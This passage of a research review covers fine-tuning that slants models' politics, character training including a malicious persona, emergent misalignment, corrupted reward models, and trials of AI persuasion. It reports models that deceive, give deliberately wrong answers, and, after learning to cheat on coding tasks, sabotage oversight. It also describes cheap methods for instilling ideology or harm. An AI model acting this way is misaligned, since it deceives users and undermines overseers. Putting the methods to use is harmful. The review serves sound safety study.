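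Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write such answers, then answers other questions as that person might. This fits the effect of tone, because a scholarly free-market economist and a friendly assistant who makes the same points are different characters. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the cause inside the model. The researchers fine-tuned four models on single political topics and compared the activity of their neurons, the small computing units in a network, before and after. They distinguished neurons involved in politics generally from those tied to one topic. If training on one topic alters the general neurons, stances on other topics would change as well.

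Part of the effect may be shallower than either account suggests. The researchers also asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose the right-hand option 45% of the time, compared with 49% for the models trained on right-leaning academic answers and 36% for those trained on left-leaning ones. Choices between east and west did not change. The shift toward turning left probably comes from an association between the political and directional meanings of "left" rather than from a political belief.

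### Checks on the spillover

The model fine-tuned on balanced economics answers serves as a control, testing whether any fine-tuning on economics makes a model extreme. It gave no extreme answers to the eight open questions, but it was more extreme than the original model on 85 prompts that push towards hard-right views, some of which state a bigoted claim as common ground. On a scale where 1 is fully extreme, the original scored 0.09 on these prompts, and the balanced and right-leaning models both scored 0.28. In a later run with more samples, the balanced model scored 0.29 and the right-leaning one scored 0.40. Some of the increase in extreme answers to these prompts therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself and not from the slant of the data.

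The balanced model also moved slightly to the right in all ten categories, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that the model associates even balanced economics with right-wing views. A simpler explanation is that the original model leaned a little left and the training taught it to give both sides. On new economics questions, its score went from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint.

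An AI judge scored all these answers, so the researchers also ran a test without one. Each model had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option on 159 questions, and a simple program counted the choices. The right-leaning economics model chose the left-wing option 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-leaning one 84%. This rules out the judge as the source of the pattern, but a forced choice has the weakness that Wachter and colleagues describe, and may exaggerate a slight preference.

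A second check used 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys to measure the model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans. The score started at +0.05 and rose to +0.07 after training on left-leaning economics. Training on right-leaning economics lowered it to +0.01, which removed most of the model's Democratic lean but did not make it lean Republican. Of the models tested, only the one trained on the country fan's taste in music moved clearly to the Republican side, at −0.06.

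Then there is the question of whether the effect is peculiar to GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google with 12 billion parameters:

| Economics data | Shift according to the AI judge | Shift in the forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Left-leaning | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Balanced | −0.06 | −0.07 |

According to the judge, the balanced data moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning data did, but in the forced-choice test the right-leaning data had by far the larger effect. The replication supports the general claim that narrow data can shift an open-weight model's stances on other subjects. It is weak evidence of the size of that shift, because the two tests' results for the right-leaning model differ by a factor of more than four.

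Finally, the researchers diluted the economics data with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift. The right-leaning model kept little of its shift, which remained significant in only two of the ten categories. As with the Qwen model trained to oppose climate action, the original model was easier to push in the direction it already leaned.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

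Prompting can also slant a model's answers, so fine-tuning is only worth the effort if it achieves more than prompting does. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), instructions to adopt a right-wing authoritarian persona moved every tested model's Political Compass result in that direction. Left-libertarian instructions worked on all the models with at least 70 billion parameters, but had mixed effects on the economic answers of smaller ones.

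Graham and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in its instructions and telling it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On new economics questions, prompting worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, with a shift of −0.22 against −0.23 for the right-leaning data and +0.22 against +0.26 for the left-leaning data. On other subjects, prompting was much weaker than fine-tuning with the right-leaning examples (−0.01 against about −0.20, averaged over the ten categories) and somewhat weaker with the left-leaning examples (+0.15 against +0.20).

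The comparison uses a fairly mild prompt. The researchers also tried a prompt that directly described a free-market economist, which moved economics answers by −0.35, further than fine-tuning did. They left it out of the main comparison because on other subjects it changed the model's tone more than its views. A blunter instruction to argue for conservative positions on every subject might have done better.

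*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) also suggests that prompting is weak. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive and centrist versions of a model were 2.4 points apart with prompts alone and 7.4 points apart after fine-tuning. Adding the prompts to the fine-tuned models brought little further gain. However, the prompted models were base models, which follow instructions poorly, so comparing fine-tuning with a prompted ordinary assistant would have been a harder test.

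The prompted models did well on another test, in which they decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills from the US Congress. The researchers placed them on the same 0-to-1 scale as real politicians. With prompts alone, one model's five political roles were in the right order, from 0.12 to 0.88. After fine-tuning, they were still in order but closer together, from 0.23 to 0.79. The task included the party of each bill's sponsor, so a prompted model could have decided mostly by party.

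*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports an alternative to prompting and training. It shifted models' politics while they were running by adjusting the output of selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. This requires access to the model's internals but no further training.

The practical advantage of fine-tuning for someone who wants to spread an ideology is that the model keeps its slant when other people download it and write their own instructions.

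### How few examples, and how fine a distinction

The smallest dataset in these studies has 50 examples of workplace advice in the style of a human-resources consultant, with an emphasis on diversity and structural causes. Training on it moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15 on unrelated subjects, about 90% of the effect of the 200 left-leaning economics answers. Two sets of 62 practical finance questions moved the model by −0.14 and +0.13. The training run on workplace advice processed about 28,000 tokens, including repeats, so a person could write the data by hand in a few days, with little need for a teacher model.

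These figures show that the thousands of examples used in *PoliTune* are not always necessary, but they don't establish a minimum. The datasets differ in subject and style as well as size, and Graham and colleagues did not train on increasing numbers of the same examples. GPT-4.1 is also much larger than the models in the other studies, and the same files had smaller effects on Gemma by the judge's score.

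Finer distinctions may require more data. Paschalides and colleagues tried to teach models five positions: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. They collected statements by 447 American politicians and sorted the politicians by the bills they had co-sponsored, assuming that like-minded legislators support the same bills. GPT-4o turned each statement into a first-person opinion and wrote a neutral question for it to answer. For example, a call to abolish the death penalty became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", in answer to a question about the speaker's view of it. This produced between 2,093 and 6,843 question-answer pairs per position. In three further exercises, the models ranked statements, filled gaps in party manifestos and identified the subjects of bills.

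The researchers first trained a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centrist version of each of three small models. They then trained each left-leaning version further into a progressive and a mainstream one, and likewise made two versions from each right-leaning one.

Distant political positions produced clearly different results, but neighbouring ones often did not. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the two right-wing positions were 1.9 points apart and the two left-wing ones 1.0, differences that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.17 and p = 0.52). In another test, the models ranked sets of five political statements. The rankings from the two left-wing versions of one model had a correlation of 0.70, which means that the versions largely agreed, although the paper counts this as successful differentiation.

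The failure may be partly due to the test, since the Political Compass was never meant to distinguish a progressive from a mainstream Democrat. It may also be due to the data, since the two groups often want the same policies and differ over how fast to pursue them, which a single sentence about abortion or taxes seldom reveals. On this evidence, a small actor can make a model recognisably left-wing or right-wing, but would have more difficulty making it imitate one faction of a party.

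### Whether preferences add anything to imitation

The studies with known training data differ in method and in who wrote the text:

| Study | Method | Text | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues, first stage | Imitation | AI-written answers | 46,801 or 255,751 |
| Bhatia and colleagues, second stage | Preferences (DPO, PPO, SimPO) | AI-written pairs | 9,453 pairs |
| Agiza and colleagues, first version | Imitation | Social media posts | 9,000 right, 11,000 left |
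| Agiza and colleagues, second version | Preferences (DPO) | AI-written pairs | 2,800 right, 2,300 left |
| *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* | Preferences (DPO) | Party manifestos | 5,000 statements per side |
| Paschalides and colleagues | Imitation | Politicians' statements, reworded by AI | 2,093 to 6,843 per position, plus other exercises |
| Graham and colleagues | Imitation | AI-written answers | 50 to 200 |

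Imitation alone can change a model's politics, and it produced the broadest shifts and the only ones from fewer than a thousand examples. Preference training can also shift them, provided the chosen and rejected answers take different sides, and it can overturn stances the model learned by imitating tens or hundreds of thousands of answers.

It is unknown whether training on preferences works better than training a model to imitate the same answers. *PoliTune* comes closest to comparing them. Agiza and colleagues found that their DPO models wrote longer, better-organised and more consistent answers than their imitation models. But the imitation models learned from social media posts, while the DPO models learned from polished prose written by a 70-billion-parameter model, so the difference in training text could explain all of the improvement.

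Preference pairs might work better than imitation for giving a model one particular opinion without other changes. If the same model writes both answers in the same style, they differ mainly in stance, so DPO should change little else. Imitation trains the model to copy everything about an answer, including its tone, and in the economics experiment tone strongly influenced how extreme the model became. Nobody has yet tested whether DPO on slanted economics answers would affect the model's answers on other subjects less than imitation does.

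There is even less evidence on AI judgement. In both sets of AI-written pairs, the labels came from the instructions given to the model that wrote the answers, and no judge model picked the more left-wing or right-wing of two answers. The closest thing to a judge was the reward model in the PPO runs, which learned from such pairs and then scored new answers. Those runs had almost no effect after training on WildChat but a considerable effect after training on Alpaca.

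Researchers could settle much of this fairly cheaply by taking the 9,453 pairs from *Value Drifts* and training three copies of a model: one to imitate only the chosen answers, one with DPO on the full pairs, and one with DPO on pairs that a judge model had labelled according to a one-line political principle. If all three copies started from the same model and took the same test, any difference between the first two would be due to the rejected answers, and any difference between the last two would be due to the judge.

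## Experiments on personas and harmful aims

Unlike a political stance, a persona affects every answer a model gives. AI companies give their assistants a persona through what they call character training, but they publish few details about it. *Open Character Training* presented the first public implementation. Maiya and colleagues applied it to three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion), and made 11 versions of each.

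Eight of the personas are mostly about manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are about values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and a malicious one hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

The training follows the steps described earlier, with DPO on a teacher model's in-character answers and then SFT on texts the student has written about itself. Because plain DPO can make even the chosen answers less likely, the researchers added a small term to the loss that rewards the model for making them more likely.

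The student writes 10,000 answers to ten reflective requests, such as to write a letter to an earlier version of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of itself. It has the constitution in its instructions while it writes, but the training data omits the constitution, so the student learns to behave the same way without it.

### Which traits the trained models choose

Economists infer people's "revealed preferences" from what they choose rather than what they say they like. The trait test described earlier applies this idea to models by having a model adopt one of two traits without naming it. Maiya and colleagues ran the test with three wordings, telling the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like itself, or one at random.

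Before training, the three models favored different traits. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was often excitable or even anxious. The average correlation between their rankings of the roughly 150 traits was 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. After training on the loving constitution, it rose to 0.87, so the constitution had largely overridden the differences between the starting models. Some of the convergence may have come from the teacher model, since all three students learned from the same one and may have picked up habits that the constitution never mentions.

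Training also made the models less likely to choose traits opposed to the persona, although the constitutions describe only what the assistant should be like. The test detected differences even between similar personas. The flourishing and loving versions both became less arrogant, but the flourishing version became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving version became gentler and more contemplative.

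### Training compared with prompting and steering

System prompts and activation steering are two cheaper ways to give a model a persona. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation starts. Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. The researcher records the numbers inside the network when the model is in character and when it isn't, takes the main difference between them, and adds a multiple of that difference to the network's numbers at each step.

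Maiya and colleagues tested how well models kept their personas when told to drop them. They gave the models 500 prompts, each followed by one of eight instructions to stop role-playing or answer normally. A small classifier, trained to recognise the 11 personas, then predicted which persona each answer came from. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and the trained models kept their personas best on average. The result for Qwen may partly reflect poor tuning, because the researchers had to find the steering strength by hand and the right values ranged from 0.7 for one model to 525 for another.

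In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in an ordinary assistant's voice, and the trained model continued when the user asked for more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it identifies every persona correctly. It also shows how often a judge model found the fully trained version's answers more coherent than those from another method.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
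|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score on the second answer, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 score on the second answer, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The self-written texts therefore seem to make the persona more stable, though the researchers didn't test whether an equal amount of other in-character text would work as well. On Gemma, the advantage in coherence over a system prompt is about one standard error above an even split, so it could be due to chance. The teacher model also judged coherence, and it may favour text that resembles its own.

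Some of the eight instructions only ask for a neutral tone, so a sarcastic model that stays sarcastic is disobeying its user. This persistence would annoy most customers, but it would suit someone who wants a persona to last when other people use the model.

### The malicious persona

The malicious persona could be trained in the same way as the others. In the trait test, it made Llama more argumentative and less remorseful. After reading examples, Maiya and colleagues judged it subtler than the cartoonish villains that other methods tend to produce. That subtlety could make it harder for an auditor to notice. They restricted access to the model files, but the method and code are public, and the training costs little.

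This persona also did worse on tests of general ability, and the size of the drop depended on the model:

| Test | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.4 → 53.9 | 74.1 → 73.5 | 60.6 → 56.8 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 59.2 → 41.9 | 59.0 → 52.7 | 59.0 → 49.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.9 → 34.1 | 54.7 → 35.6 | 43.9 → 35.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 60.8 → 56.7 | 59.2 → 58.2 | 50.1 → 53.8 |
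| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 72.6 → 68.8 | 59.5 → 67.2 | 61.2 → 61.8 |

The scores could have fallen because the training damaged the models' knowledge, or because it taught them to give wrong answers to questions they could still answer correctly. Maiya and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The malicious constitution calls for plausible but misleading information, so many of the teacher's answers to factual questions contained deliberate errors. The scores also fell most on tests that require factual knowledge.

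Qwen provides the best support for this view. Its MMLU score barely changed, so most of its knowledge was evidently intact, yet its TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points. About 7 of those points may have nothing to do with malice, because the loving and flourishing versions of Qwen lost that much too. The question remains open for Llama. Its two benevolent versions lost only 2 or 3 points on MMLU, within the margin of error, so character training in itself doesn't explain the malicious version's 13.5-point drop. But that comparison cannot distinguish damaged knowledge from deliberate error, because only the malicious version was trained on false answers. A short round of training on correct answers to unrelated questions could help settle this, since a quick recovery in the score would mean the model had kept the knowledge.

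### Training a disposition that has a right answer

Whether a model is "loving" is a matter of judgement. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, chose a trait that they could define exactly. They wanted models that dislike gambling with resources, on the theory that an AI agent with bad aims would then accept a modest payment to cooperate rather than risk a rebellion. Their constitutions give the value of an amount of money x as

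u(x) = −e^(−αx)

where α, set to 0.01 per dollar, controls how strongly the agent dislikes risk. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an average value of −(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × e^0), or −0.684. A certain payment of $38 has the same value. The agent should therefore take a sure $39 over the coin flip, but prefer the coin flip to a sure $37.

The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Each model being trained, called the student, answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its instructions, then calculated how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the copy's. This form of AI feedback needs neither a larger teacher nor preference pairs.

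The Gemma models came close to matching their prompted copies, while the Qwen models improved much less on average. Gemma's behaviour barely changed over roughly the first 2 million tokens and then shifted sharply, so a trainer who stopped early might have concluded the method didn't work. On all four models, statements about identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than rules for particular situations. Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made the result worse.

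Dhoot and colleagues also checked whether the disposition carried over to other kinds of decision. In four altered tests, one of which required the model to act through a software tool, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original test questions managed 46% to 57%. These figures overstate the method's typical performance because they come from the best of twelve constitutions. On Gemma, the directly trained models did at least as well. The larger Gemma model had also learned to avoid risk but not how much to avoid, and it was too cautious on every gamble close to the tipping point.

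The one consistent side effect was that all four models became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward to a larger, later one, although nothing in the constitution called for this. Their scores on a revised version of MMLU, a test of general ability, stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can also acquire a harmful character without a constitution that describes one. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then sometimes recommended violence or argued that AI should enslave humans when asked about matters unrelated to programming. This spread from narrow bad training to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. It resembles the way slanted economics answers changed a model's views on other subjects.

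Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that flawed code is one of many kinds of training data that can make a model broadly misaligned. They had a model write correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any one field, but not after training on the correct ones. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, partly because training on absurd errors led to satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

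They argue that training on bad car advice makes the model more likely to write as a villain, a kind of character it already knows from pretraining, because a villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give such advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many components that people can often interpret. One component that became more active after the bad training normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Boosting it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

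Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to personas. Blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an unmodified model made it misaligned. The directions overlap with one that represents ordinary assistant behaviour, but removing the overlap did not change the result, which suggests that the block did not work by disrupting the model in general.

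Soligo et al. (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad advice in one field and stay well behaved elsewhere, but only if training adds a penalty for changing its other behaviour. Learning to behave badly in general fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances.

### Feedback that rewards harm

In the experiments with incorrect answers, the model had thousands of bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues then trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, without such examples, using reinforcement learning with a second model as the grader. One version of the grader gave high scores to inaccurate answers and the other to accurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers produced broad misalignment that grew during training, and the effect was much stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Some of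 the models' written reasoning began to mention alternative personas, including a "bad boy".

The grader gave the model only scores, which carry far less information than written answers, so the model must have drawn the character of a malicious assistant from what it already knew. The experiment is also the clearest evidence so far that AI feedback in the strict sense, without any examples to imitate, can change a model's character. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI judge's scores can also remove a model's refusals while leaving it largely as useful as before.

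The reward model may be an easier target than the language model it trains. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two open reward models on 1,000 preference pairs each, with harmful medical or financial advice marked as chosen. One model, which had never preferred the harmful answer before, then did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven fields outside its training data. A control version, trained to prefer polite medical advice, favoured harm in 9.5% of pairs. The harmful versions lost only about 5 points on a standard test of reward models, so a developer who checked only the overall score of a downloaded model could miss the problem. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with a corrupted reward model, so the danger to other people's models remains an inference.

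They did train language models on the same pairs, which allows a comparison that the political studies lack. Models trained to imitate the harmful answers gave misaligned replies to between 1.2% and 8% of open questions. Models trained with DPO on the full pairs gave none in 800 replies. This fits the earlier suggestion that training on preference pairs changes a model more narrowly than imitation does.

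There are reasons for caution, however. When Puri and Prakash measured the probabilities given to ready-made answers, they found that DPO made one of the two language models more inclined towards harmful advice in other fields, and more so than imitation did. The change did not appear in the model's replies to open questions. A single pass through 1,000 pairs may also be too little training for DPO. In *Open Character Training*, DPO alone was enough to produce a recognisable persona.

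### How dependable the effect is

Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment happens. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became reliably more misaligned in both runs. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of seven cases, the researchers could have stopped training before it appeared, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task.

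Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found the effect in much smaller models and saw no clear relation to size. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and counted eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on subjects outside the training data. Each score is the rise in a behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible:

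Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 40% of its answers before training and 70% after, Δ is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The average Δ over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with the highest value for a model with 14 billion parameters. Versions trained on harmless answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, so the content of the answers caused the increase.

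The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The models in the second had at most 70 billion parameters, below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a reliable effect, and insecure code was a weak trigger of misalignment in that study too. Models trained on it gave no misaligned answers on average to the eight questions that most earlier studies use. Other data can have a much stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But the choice of data doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger relation to model size with medical data.

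Part of the effect may also be an artifact of how researchers build their datasets. Wang and colleagues undid the misalignment from insecure code with fewer than 200 good examples, which suggests that it is shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recoveries but attributes them largely to a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

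The most affected model in Domingues and colleagues' study also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its "deception" may have been error. Lost ability complicated the malicious persona results too. Deception scores rose in every model, but the original models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time by this measure. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) had a deception score of 0.425, which would mean a rise to 71% from a starting rate of 50%.

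The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters), were the least affected overall, with averages of 0.079 and 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. But Dhoot and colleagues made both models more risk-averse, also using LoRA. Models that resist the accidental spread of bad behaviour can evidently still learn a disposition trained into them on purpose, although neither team tried this with a harmful disposition.

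### Acting a character and pursuing a goal

The models in *Open Character Training* and those that Puri and Prakash used all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Results from larger models suggest that their dispositions can be changed too, but no one has yet tried the full method on a model near the frontier.

AI judges also did much of the scoring. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judge models score the same 100 answers and found only moderate agreement, with a correlation of 0.60. Domingues and colleagues averaged the scores of two judges from different companies and checked them against one person's ratings. A good deal of judging error would not erase a large difference, such as a jump from zero to 40%, but it might erase a small difference between models.

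The larger limitation is that these tests mostly measure how a model talks rather than what it does. Most use single answers, and Maiya and colleagues' longest test of persistence has two turns. One piece of malicious advice is weaker evidence of a harmful aim than a model keeping the same aim through a long task, adapting when its first plan fails and hiding what it is doing. The tests of the risk-averse models came closest to measuring this behavior, because some decisions involved a tool, but each decision was separate.

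A model's behaviour in conversation can be a poor guide to its behaviour on tasks. One Anthropic model became misaligned as a result of learning to cheat on programming exercises. According to the summary that thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned as an agent. In OpenAI's experiments, a model that learned to cheat on coding problems scored zero for misalignment on the usual test questions, yet became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

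In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to exploit their rewards but did not become broadly misaligned. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* covers 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in three training environments. Larger models behaved better in some environments and exploited users more in others. Someone who wanted a model to pursue a harmful goal therefore could not rely on a malicious persona or a reward for cheating to instill that goal.

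## Trials of persuasion on people

The experiments described so far measured what trained models write. Only trials on people can show whether those answers change anyone's mind. In December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest set of such trials then available in *Science*, as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

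Researchers ran three online experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated a political proposal from 0 (total opposition) to 100 (total support), chatted with a language model, and then rated the proposal again. One proposal was that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The researchers told the model which of 707 positions to argue for and which of eight strategies to use. A control group mostly chatted with a model about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between the two groups' average ratings after the chat.

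The paper reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so the number of individuals was 42,357. Between them, they talked with 19 models. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Larger models were more persuasive. Among open models with the same chat training, each tenfold increase in pretraining computing added about 1.8 points. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Giving a model personal details about the participant added 0.4 points on average.

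### How the reward model chose replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was to fine-tune two open models to imitate the AI's messages in about 9,300 conversations from the first experiment, selected because the participants' views had shifted unusually far.

The second used a reward model and worked as follows:

1. The first experiment supplied 56,283 conversations, along with each participant's attitudes before and after and their ratings of the conversation.
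2. The researchers cut each conversation off at successive points. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the part up to the cut, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be.
3. In the second experiment, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies to each message from a participant.
4. The reward model scored all 12, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

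The reward model never changed the persuading model's parameters. It acted as a filter on the output.

The table gives each version's effect in the second experiment, in points above the control group.

| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reply selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model (8 billion parameters) | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Large open model (405 billion parameters) | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
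| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.55 | not tested | 8.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | not tested | 11.50 | not tested |

Reply selection added 2.32 points across the two open models. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. For commercial models, selection added only 0.63 points on average over two experiments. The researchers suggest that these models' possible replies to a message may be more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

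### A 51% gain in points

The paper's headline figure is that training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure is for the small open model, whose effect rose by 3.04 points, from 5.93 to 8.97. If the control group's average rating were 60, people who talked with the ordinary small model would average about 66, and people who talked with the improved one about 69. The 51% is the increase in the size of the effect, not in the number of people who changed their minds.

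The other headline figure, 27% for prompting, is also a relative increase. Models told only to be persuasive had an effect of 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, a gain of 2.26 points.

The 51% is also the best case. The same method improved the large open model by 28%.

With reply selection, the small model did as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, since the gap between 8.97 and 8.55 points is well within the margin of error. It did not match the best commercial models of the time, such as a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of 11.76 points in the third experiment.

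The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. That description is loose, because fine-tuning the small model left it at 6.72 points. It caught up only when a second, much larger model, which the researchers had also fine-tuned, selected its replies.

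### What the result implies for AI feedback

The reward model that scored the replies had learned what persuades people from the self-reported attitudes of tens of thousands of people. The method therefore relied on human data, as RLHF does, even though using a model to score replies resembles AI feedback.

Those data are expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues don't give a price, but Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) paid participants $15 an hour in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. At that rate, a nine-minute conversation costs $2.25, and 56,283 of them cost about $127,000, not counting any pay for filling in questionnaires. This is more than 900 times the estimate for the poetic assistant. The scorer was also a commercial model that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could refuse such a job. An open-weight scorer might work as well, but the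 experiments didn't include one.

The trials are therefore not evidence that a small actor could make a model more persuasive with cheap AI labels. Replacing the participants with a simulated listener would avoid the need for human data. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses such a listener and bases the reward after each turn on the change in its beliefs. However, a model that learns to persuade a simulation won't necessarily persuade people. A small actor could more easily tell a model to use facts in its arguments, which costs nothing and gained almost as many points as reply selection did.

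A smaller trial produced a different result for imitation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Some of the texts came from a small open model at three stages: after training on conspiracy writing, after further imitation of persuasive arguments, and after preference training on pairs ranked by their effect on human readers. Imitation increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference training added almost nothing further. With an increase of 0.30, the average reader in the imitation group moved further than about 62% of readers in the conspiracy-only group.

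This result warrants caution because the researchers did not preregister the trial, and the preference pairs came from the same dataset as the imitation examples, so they may have contained little new information. The trial also found that GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, whereas a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 6 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment. However, in a follow-up analysis in the trial's paper, GPT-4 did better than the neutral text at every level of initial attitude, which is hard to reconcile with the raw averages.

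### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were accurate. They used one AI model to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the second model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate.

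The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply selection, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Imitation, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Telling the large open model to invent evidence | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

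The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

The last row of the table suggests that falsehoods are not what persuades people, since a model with permission to lie was no more persuasive. The number of claims matters more. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the errors may occur because a model producing so many claims runs out of reliable facts and starts using weaker ones. But the number of claims can't explain all of the persuasion. Reply selection added 2.32 points but only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points.

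Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30%, or roughly seven, were false or misleading, compared with about one in the average conversation.

### Conversations with slanted models

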